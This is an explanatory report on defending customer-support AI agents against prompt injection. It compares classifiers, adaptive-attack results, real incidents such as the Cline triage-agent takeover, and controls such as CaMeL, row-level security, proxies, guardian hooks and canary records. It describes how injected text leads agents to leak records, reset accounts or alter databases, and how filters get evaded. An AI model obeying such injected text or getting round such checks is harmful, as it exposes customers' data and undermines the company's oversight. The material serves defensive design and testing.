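A classifier can check text before the agent acts on it, or check a tool call before the software runs it. Anthropic uses both. Its prompt injection probes inspect tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

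The next table shows how much the probes helped against the newer version of Shade. The attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios, and all the models used extended thinking.

| Model | Successful tries, no probes | Successful tries, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
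| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped about four out of five otherwise successful tries on Opus 5, but only about one in five on Sonnet 5. With 200 tries, the attacker still broke at least 35 of the 40 scenarios for every model. The probes help a lot if the company notices the attacker's early failed tries and cuts them off, but very little otherwise.

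Both layers together did better in the browser tests. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 tries succeeded against Fable 5.1, and with auto mode none did. If the tries were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.3% could still produce that zero. The attacks were also less demanding, because red-teamers had developed them against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the new one or its safeguards.

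Two layers of defense work best together when they fail for different reasons. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both. But a support agent's most damaging tool call may be an ordinary customer lookup with the wrong customer's number in it. A tool-call classifier is unlikely to block that lookup unless its input includes the identity of the person making the request.

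**A classifier can also weaken another defence.** Anthropic's classifier for dangerous cybersecurity requests passes some of Fable 5.1's work to the older Opus 4.8. In the test with the newer Shade attacker, it passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

That doesn't prove Fable 5.1 would have resisted everything, because the requests that trigger the classifier may be the ones with the strongest attacks. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the switch made no noticeable difference. But a company should find out whether its supplier ever substitutes another model, and test that model too.

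### What false alarms cost

Anthropic's tables report attack success but not the probes' false-alarm rate, so readers can't weigh the attacks stopped against the honest inputs flagged. Suppose a support desk receives 5,000 tickets a day, five of them hostile, and its filter catches 80% of hostile tickets and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On an average day, the filter would catch four hostile tickets and flag about 50 honest ones.

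- Hostile tickets flagged: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- Honest tickets flagged: 4,995 × 0.01 = about 50
- Share of flagged tickets that are hostile: 4 ÷ 54, or about 7%

Support staff can manage 54 flagged tickets a day if the filter sends the tickets to them. If it rejects them automatically instead, about 50 honest customers a day get no help, and one hostile ticket still gets through. The false-alarm rate could be higher in support than elsewhere, because ordinary tickets are full of commands.

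Stricter cleaning of the text can also damage the agent's work directly, as Choi and colleagues found when they removed suspicious punctuation.

### When the attacker moves second

A filter that blocks every known attack may still fail against attacks designed to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

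The defences had looked strong because their inventors tested them on fixed sets of attacks that weren't designed to beat those particular defences. The paper shows that a low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. Filters are still useful against people who copy old attacks.

Anthropic cites the paper and now publishes adaptive tests alongside fixed ones. It also argues that the adaptive tests give the attacker unrealistic advantages. Shade practises on the test scenarios and gets many tries, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt.

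This reply is only partly convincing for support agents. Anyone can write to a support form, often from a new account each time. Attackers can also do much of their practice where the target can't see it. Zenity's researchers practised on a replica of a company's agent, and Gray Swan trained the older Shade attacker on earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones, where it still had some success.

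Detection can still lower an attacker's odds considerably. If each failed ticket had a 10% chance of alerting someone, an attacker would have a 12% chance of sending 20 failed tickets unnoticed. Few published tests include a defender who responds to such alerts, so their results for 200 tries are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

Better measurement would also show which part of a system changed the attack success rate. Based on a study of 14 models, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes a method for this that combines adaptive attacks with isolating one variable at a time. A company can do something similar by running the same attacks with and without a filter, keeping the model, tools and instructions the same.

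### Do criminals use these attacks?

Some attacks succeed in real use, but few such cases are publicly documented compared with the number of laboratory demonstrations. The largest known case involving a support agent is the Instagram takeovers, in which the attackers needed no hidden text or optimised attack.

A case from February 2026 is closer to the ticket experiments. Cline, an open-source coding assistant, used an AI agent to triage bug reports, which anyone could post on its GitHub page. In a post called *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could take over the agent through text in a report's title and then gain access to the credentials for publishing new versions. About a week later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline that installed a second program on developers' computers. Khan attributes the theft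 to the same weakness.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. According to Cross, IBM puts the average cost of a breach from prompt injection at $5.89 million. This suggests that some companies blame injection for real losses, but an average doesn't show how many. OWASP's incident data suggests that prompt injection is a smaller problem, since it falls outside the top ten.

Criminals may have easier methods, as the Instagram attackers did. Some attacks also probably go unrecorded, because a company that finds a leak may never connect it to a ticket from weeks earlier. Nobody has good enough data to say how much each explanation contributes.

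A bank can't predict how many incidents it will have from a laboratory success rate alone. It also needs to know how many attempts to expect and, to estimate its losses, how much each success would cost. It can roughly measure the number of attempts by keeping every ticket and document that its filters flag and having someone read a sample.

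## Which controls limit what a manipulated agent can do?

Some attacks will get past any model and any filter, so a company also has to limit the damage they can do. The most reliable way is to control which records an agent can open and which changes it can make with ordinary software. If a manipulated model requests another customer's passport record, the database won't return it.

TrendAI calls such controls deterministic and argues that prompt hardening and classifiers, which it calls probabilistic, should never decide whether an agent acts. TrendAI, which sells security products, gives no measurements of its layered design and argues for it by reasoning about its own three demonstrations. Most of that reasoning is sound, and other researchers have measured some related designs.

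### Permissions tied to the customer

An agent should have at most the permissions of the person it serves. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* and advise companies to cut the permissions further where they can. For a furniture shop's chatbot, they suggest that the software either ask for the customer's credentials whenever the agent tries to act, for example to start a return, or restrict the agent to that customer's data for the whole session. With either method, the customer number has to come from the login system, not the conversation.

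This closes the privilege gap for logged-in customers. An attacker who takes over the agent in their own session can reach only their own orders and address, though they may still persuade it to issue a refund they aren't owed. Customers also remain exposed if someone tricks them into pasting hostile text into the chat. The agent, acting with that customer's permissions, could then put their details into a link that sends the data to the attacker when the customer clicks it.

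An agent that works through a queue of tickets has no logged-in customer, but the company can run each ticket as a separate job with access only to the records of the customer who submitted it. Sotiropoulos recommends credentials tied to a single workflow, which would suit this arrangement.

### Row-level security

Row-level security applies the same limit inside the database. An administrator attaches a condition to a table, such as requiring the customer number in a row to match that of the current session. The database then adds this condition to every query, so an agent that requests the whole passport table gets only the current customer's row.

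TrendAI recommends row-level security for the passport pipeline, where the agent needs the table but not most of its rows. In the token experiment, the simpler fix is to deny the triage agent access to the table of secrets.

Row-level security is easy to set up wrongly. In PostgreSQL, it doesn't apply to superusers or, by default, to the table's owner, so the agent must not connect as either. Many applications keep the customer number in a session setting, which an agent could change if it can run arbitrary SQL. The company should give each session credentials that fix the customer's identity, or stop the agent from writing SQL. Row-level security also doesn't cover copies of the data outside the database, such as those in a search index or a log, so these need their own protection.

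### A proxy that allows only listed operations

A capability proxy is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and passes on only the operations on a list. TrendAI's version checks the type of operation, the table and the column. A triage agent's list might cover reading tickets and updating their priority. Installing encryption functions isn't on that list, so the proxy blocks the request without analyzing the ticket's wording.

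An agent's permissions should list what it may do, because a list of forbidden inputs can miss some, as the one in Amazon's PostgreSQL server did. A stricter design replaces SQL with a few named operations and checks their arguments. A refund tool, for instance, could reject any amount above the price paid and any second refund on the same order.

Allowed operations can still do harm. A proxy that permitted reads of the passport table without checking rows would have let the passport leak. The proxy also has to work as its maker claims. TrendAI advises companies to check the source code of third-party components, since the documentation for the flawed PostgreSQL server called it read-only. It also advises them to pin each Docker package to an exact version so that an update can't change it unnoticed.

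### Separate reading and writing agents

TrendAI also suggests splitting the work between a reading agent that can't change anything and a writing agent with only a few narrow permissions. The reading agent must send its output in a fixed data format, known as a typed handoff, because free text could carry the attacker's instructions to the writing agent. In TrendAI's example, the message contains only a ticket number and a priority of 1, 2 or 3.

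Very little stolen data can leak through such a format. A choice among three priorities carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information. A random 16-digit number carries about 53 bits, so leaking one would take at least 34 tickets, and only if the attacker could see the priorities. The ticket number is the weak point of the example, because a manipulated reading agent could enter the number of someone else's ticket and change its priority. The software that started the job already has the correct number and should fill it in.

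The split suits triage better than conversation, because a reply to a customer has to contain free text. The company has to make sure the agent writing the reply has received only that customer's data.

The next table estimates how each control would have affected four of the attacks described earlier, if the company had set it up correctly.

| Control | Passport leak | Token ticket | Encryption ticket | Instagram takeovers |
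|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions of the verified customer | Stops it | Stops it | Limits it to the attacker's own record | Stops them only if the identity check works |
| Row-level security | Stops it | Stops it, but denying the table is simpler | Limits it to the attacker's own record | No effect |
| Proxy with listed operations | No effect unless it checks rows | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
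| Separate agents, fixed format | Stops it if the reading agent sees only the applicant's document | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard with current language models, so their six patterns are for agents with narrower jobs.

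| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Distort the answer about their own document |
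| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Corrupt the values that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and any helper models | Corrupt the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimization | Software deletes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query |

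A shop could use the action selector for password problems. The agent would send the customer a link to the settings page but have no tool for resetting a password. It would be less helpful, because it couldn't handle requests the developers hadn't foreseen.

Map-reduce suits decisions about applicants. In the paper's CV-screening example, a candidate can still inflate their own score with hidden text but can't affect how the agent scores anyone else. Map-reduce would also protect a bank's other customers, but a fraudster cares mainly about their own application. The paper analyzes ten such cases by argument and recommends combining patterns, but it doesn't measure attack rates or how much less useful the agents become.

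### How CaMeL separates plans from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns and adds rules about where data may go. Suppose a logged-in customer asks a support agent to send their latest invoice to the accountant mentioned in an earlier email.

1. A privileged model reads the customer's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, finds the accountant's address in the email and sends the invoice there.
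2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. A quarantined model with no tools reads the email and returns an address, which the privileged model never sees.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the invoice goes out, a policy written in code checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

Text hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the email. The hidden text can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Only the policy can block that, for example by letting invoices go only to addresses on the customer's record.

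CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which works for an assistant serving its owner. In a support chat, however, the user may be the attacker, and CaMeL alone wouldn't stop the agent from planning a forbidden refund that the user requests. CaMeL fits ticket triage and passport extraction better, because there the company sets the task and only the document is untrusted.

### How much security, and at what cost?

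*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a central agent hands work to specialised ones. The study adapted the AgentDojo benchmark and ran 949 attack cases per model in each configuration. In one configuration, every agent ran CaMeL separately. In another, called multi-CaMeL, the agents also kept instructions and data apart when they passed work to each other.

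| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In each of the few attacks that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents, one agent took text it had treated as untrusted data and put it into its request to the next agent, which treated the whole request as an instruction from its user. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, a notification agent manipulated this way sent a summary of job applicants' details to the right colleague on Slack, but also emailed it to an outsider. The result supports TrendAI's argument that splitting an agent in two achieves little if free text can pass between the halves.

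CaMeL also lowered the share of tasks that agents completed on a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Those two models already resisted at least 98.5% of attempts in the attack test, so they had almost no room to improve. But the test used fixed attacks, and adaptive attackers have done far better against recent models, so the benefit in real use could be much larger.

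The test also left out CaMeL's data policies, and AgentDojo's attacks are instructions rather than forged data. Some of Choi and colleagues' forgeries got past CaMeL's normal version. The strict version stopped them all but completed far fewer tasks.

Simpler rules on tool calls may suit a support desk better than CaMeL. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent cut attack success from 34.7% to 3.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 63.2% to 57.9%. With CaMeL, attack success fell to 0.3%, but the agent completed just 28.1% of the tasks.

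Progent did much worse in *INFUSE* (2026), which tested agents that run shell commands. Progent cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usefulness scores. A simplified control based on CaMeL barely changed the attack success rate. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations, which left out much of CaMeL. A shell is also hard to write rules for, because one tool can do almost anything and a rule loose enough for ordinary work may also allow an attack. A support agent with six narrow tools should be easier to write rules for.

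CaMeL's policies check each tool call separately, just before the agent makes it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it runs. It maps every possible sequence of steps in the plan and tests them against rules about order, such as requiring confirmation before the agent isolates a computer from the network. A support desk could use the same method to require proof of identity before changing an email address. For a single rule like that, it is simpler to build the check into the tool that changes the address.

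### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a quick test. Within one session, an agent should do no more than two of these three things:

- process untrusted input
- reach sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision by a person or another reliable check. The rule is broader than Willison's "lethal trifecta" because it also covers attacks that change data without stealing any, such as encrypting customers' email addresses.

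Most useful support agents need all three. Meta's assistant needed all three when it began resetting Instagram passwords the following spring. Under Meta's rule, it therefore needed a reliable check, such as comparing email addresses, which the bug skipped.

Keeping to the limit of two doesn't make an agent safe. An onboarding agent that reads an applicant's documents and the bank's data, but only writes recommendations for an analyst, stays within the limit, yet hidden text in the documents could still bias its recommendation.

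### What does the Agent Control Standard specify?

Companies now have to work out how to apply their rules to each agent product they use. The Agent Control Standard, donated to OWASP in 2026, aims to standardize this. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms provide points where outside software can intervene, and how that software enforces safety policies.

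These points are called hooks. At each one, the platform pauses and describes the next step to a separate program, the "Guardian Agent". The draft *Agent Control Standard* (version 0.1.0) lets the guardian return one of five verdicts: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. It defines 16 hooks and requires at least six, which cover the start and end of a session, incoming messages, tool calls, their results and the agent's replies. Optional profiles add an inventory of the agent's models and tools, cryptographic signatures, and labels showing the source of each piece of data.

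The standard specifies how to request a verdict but leaves the policy to the company, so a guardian that allowed every password reset could still conform. Without the data labels, a support agent's guardian may be unable to determine whether a customer number came from the login system or from the ticket. The guardian should be ordinary code wherever possible, since one built on a language model could also be fooled.

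The standard is also at an early stage. Montenegro (2026), in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, reports that it began inside Zenity and launched in May. By June, major agent frameworks had not built in support for it. Montenegro lists three verdicts, but Pillar Security, a vendor involved in the standard, also describes five. In June, Microsoft released a separate specification with the same initials, the Agent Control Specification, and lists its verdicts as allow, warn, deny and escalate. Montenegro expects this kind of fragmentation to last because platforms have a commercial reason to keep control of governance.

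Montenegro also argues that no such standard can show whether a person authorised a particular action if they gave the agent only a broad goal. This is less of a problem for a support agent with a short list of tasks, because the company can decide in advance which actions the agent may take for each task.

### Account recovery, reworked

On Instagram, the system sent a code to an address the attacker supplied. In a safer design, the agent can start account recovery but can't choose where the code goes or decide whether the person has passed verification.

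1. The customer tells the agent they are locked out and gives a username. The agent calls a tool that starts a recovery and has no field for an email address.
2. Software outside the model looks up the account. It asks for a passkey, which is a cryptographic key stored on the customer's device or in a password manager, or sends a code to a contact already on record.
3. The customer enters the proof on a separate page. The agent learns only whether they passed.
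4. The software records the requested change as pending and alerts the owner at every existing address, with a way to cancel.
5. After a delay, the software makes the change.

Asking for this proof is a form of step-up authentication. The next table compares the design with SP 800-63B-4, the volume of NIST's guidelines that covers authentication.

| Part of the design | What NIST requires |
|---|---|
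| Proof, for an account with two-factor authentication | Two recovery codes obtained by different methods, or one code plus another login method already on the account, or a repeat of the original identity check |
| Proof, for an account with only a password | One recovery code: saved earlier, sent to an address on record, or sent to a trusted contact |
| Expiry of codes | 10 minutes by text or voice call, 24 hours by email, 21 days by post within the contiguous United States |
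| Alert | A notice to every notification address except postal ones, with instructions for disputing the change; a letter as well in some cases |
| Delay | None, though NIST notes that recovery may involve long waits |

A single emailed code therefore isn't enough to recover an account with two-factor authentication. But a customer who has forgotten a password and still has a working passkey can authenticate with the passkey and choose a new password, because NIST treats this as adding a new login method rather than recovering an account.

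The delay is an extra safeguard that only helps if the owner sees the alert. An attacker who controls the owner's mailbox receives both the code and the warning, so the company should also alert a second address or phone and block changes to those contacts while a recovery is pending.

When a customer reports a stolen phone, an agent should be able to lock the account quickly, with stronger proof required to unlock it. NIST requires services to disable a compromised login method promptly, and asks for only one form of authentication to report the loss. It reasons that failing to disable a stolen login method usually does more harm than disabling one by mistake.

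### Passport extraction, reworked

In a safer version of TrendAI's pipeline, the model has no tools. Software opens a case for the applicant and sends the model only the text of that applicant's passport. Ordinary code then checks the fields the model returns and writes them to the applicant's record through a connection limited to that row.

Besides checking dates and issuing authorities, the code can reject a document number in the wrong format. It can also recalculate the check digits in the passport's machine-readable zone, which catches many misread characters but not a forgery with correct check digits. It can restrict only the length and characters of a name. An attacker might still get a false name into the field, but the model can't leak another customer's name there because it was never given one.

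Text that passes these checks is still untrusted. If a second agent reads the name field when deciding the application, any instruction that fits in the field could reach it. The deciding agent also needs the results of a search for duplicate accounts across all customers. Software can run that search and give the agent only "possible duplicate" or "none found". The bank shouldn't show the applicant even that result, since it could reveal that someone else is a customer.

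None of this tells the bank whether the passport is genuine. Document and liveness checks still have to do that.

### When should a person approve?

Human approval can cover requests that are too unusual for fixed rules and too risky to leave to a model, such as a large refund on an order with conflicting records. TrendAI would also hold bulk changes, changes to a database's structure and writes outside the agent's normal job until a person approves them. It insists on a human reviewer because the same attack could fool another agent.

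The reviewer has to see the exact action because an attack can also shape the agent's summary, as it did in the encryption experiment. TrendAI would show the reviewer the actual SQL, the table and the number of rows affected. In that case, the query affected the whole customers table. But few support staff can read SQL, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that commands are often hard to understand for people who aren't computer experts. Ordinary code can turn the call into a fixed form that shows the account, the old and new values, and the result of the identity check.

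Human reviewers have limited attention. If a company has 5,000 conversations a day and sends 1% of them for approval, reviewers have 50 decisions to make, which takes two and a half hours at three minutes each. At 20%, they have 1,000 decisions and 50 hours of work, and many will probably start approving without reading. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research showing that people stop reading prompts they find annoying and that lay users often rely too heavily on a computer's suggestions. A company can measure its reviewers' attention by occasionally adding a test request that they ought to refuse, though attackers can mislead careful reviewers too.

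### Logs, decoys and alarms

A company needs a log of every tool call to find out what an attacker did. TrendAI recommends recording the full input and output, the time, and the text that triggered the call. A database log usually lacks the triggering text, so it can show that the agent read the tokens table but not which ticket prompted it. MCP servers may not keep such a log by default. The log will contain customers' personal data, so the company has to restrict who can read it. No agent should be able to change it.

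The Agent Control Standard makes tampering easier to detect by chaining log entries together with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data. In simplified form:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

Changing an old entry changes every later hash. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the company should keep copies of recent ones elsewhere. The standard's basic version requires the chain to cover only a description of each step. A company needs the optional audit profile to cover the full content of each request.

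A decoy record, also called a canary record, is a fake customer, passport or access key that no legitimate task should touch, so any access by an agent raises an alarm. Decoys work best against bulk theft. If 100 of 100,000 records are decoys, an attacker who reads 3,000 records at random has about a 95% chance of hitting at least one. Looking up a single chosen victim will almost certainly not trigger the alarm. The attack in the passport experiment read recent records, so a bank would have to keep adding new decoys. It would also have to exempt legitimate scans of the whole table from the alarm, such as the search for duplicate accounts.

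TrendAI prefers simple alarm rules to software that learns an agent's normal behaviour, because language models vary so much from run to run that such software raises false alarms. It suggests an alarm when an agent does any of the following:

- tries to change the structure of a database
- queries a table outside its job
- ends a transaction and then writes data in the same query
- makes more tool calls than a set limit for one task

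These rules closely match TrendAI's attacks, so they may miss others. A support desk should add rules for its own risks, such as one that flags an unusual number of accounts changing email addresses in one day. Someone also needs to be available at all hours to switch off the tool as soon as an alarm goes off.

### What the controls cost

**Locked-out customers** suffer most from strict account recovery. Some people lose access to their phone and email at the same time and never saved a recovery code. A bank can repeat its original identity check, though this can again expose it to forged documents and faces. A social network that never checked identities can't do this, and under NIST's rules a customer with no code, recovery address or trusted contact can't get the account back. Companies can prevent some of these lockouts by asking customers to set up a second login method in advance, as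 NIST recommends.

Delays also affect many honest people for each theft they prevent. Suppose a company handles 10,000 recoveries a month, and 20 come from impostors who have passed the proof. A three-day delay gives 18 of the 20 account owners time to object. The other 9,980 requests come from honest customers, who wait a total of 29,940 days, or about 1,660 days for each takeover prevented. If 9,000 of these customers can use a passkey and skip the delay, the total falls to 2,940 days, or about 160 per takeover. This assumes that none of the impostors has a passkey, which is plausible because a passkey is much harder to steal than a code.

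These controls vary widely in how much engineering they require. Many databases already include table permissions and row-level security, so a company can often add them without replacing the agent. A proxy needs a list of operations that someone keeps up to date as the product changes. CaMeL requires more work, because developers have to describe the exact output of every tool in advance and write policies for the data. A small shop that can't do this work can leave password resets and email changes to its existing account pages and have the agent send customers there.
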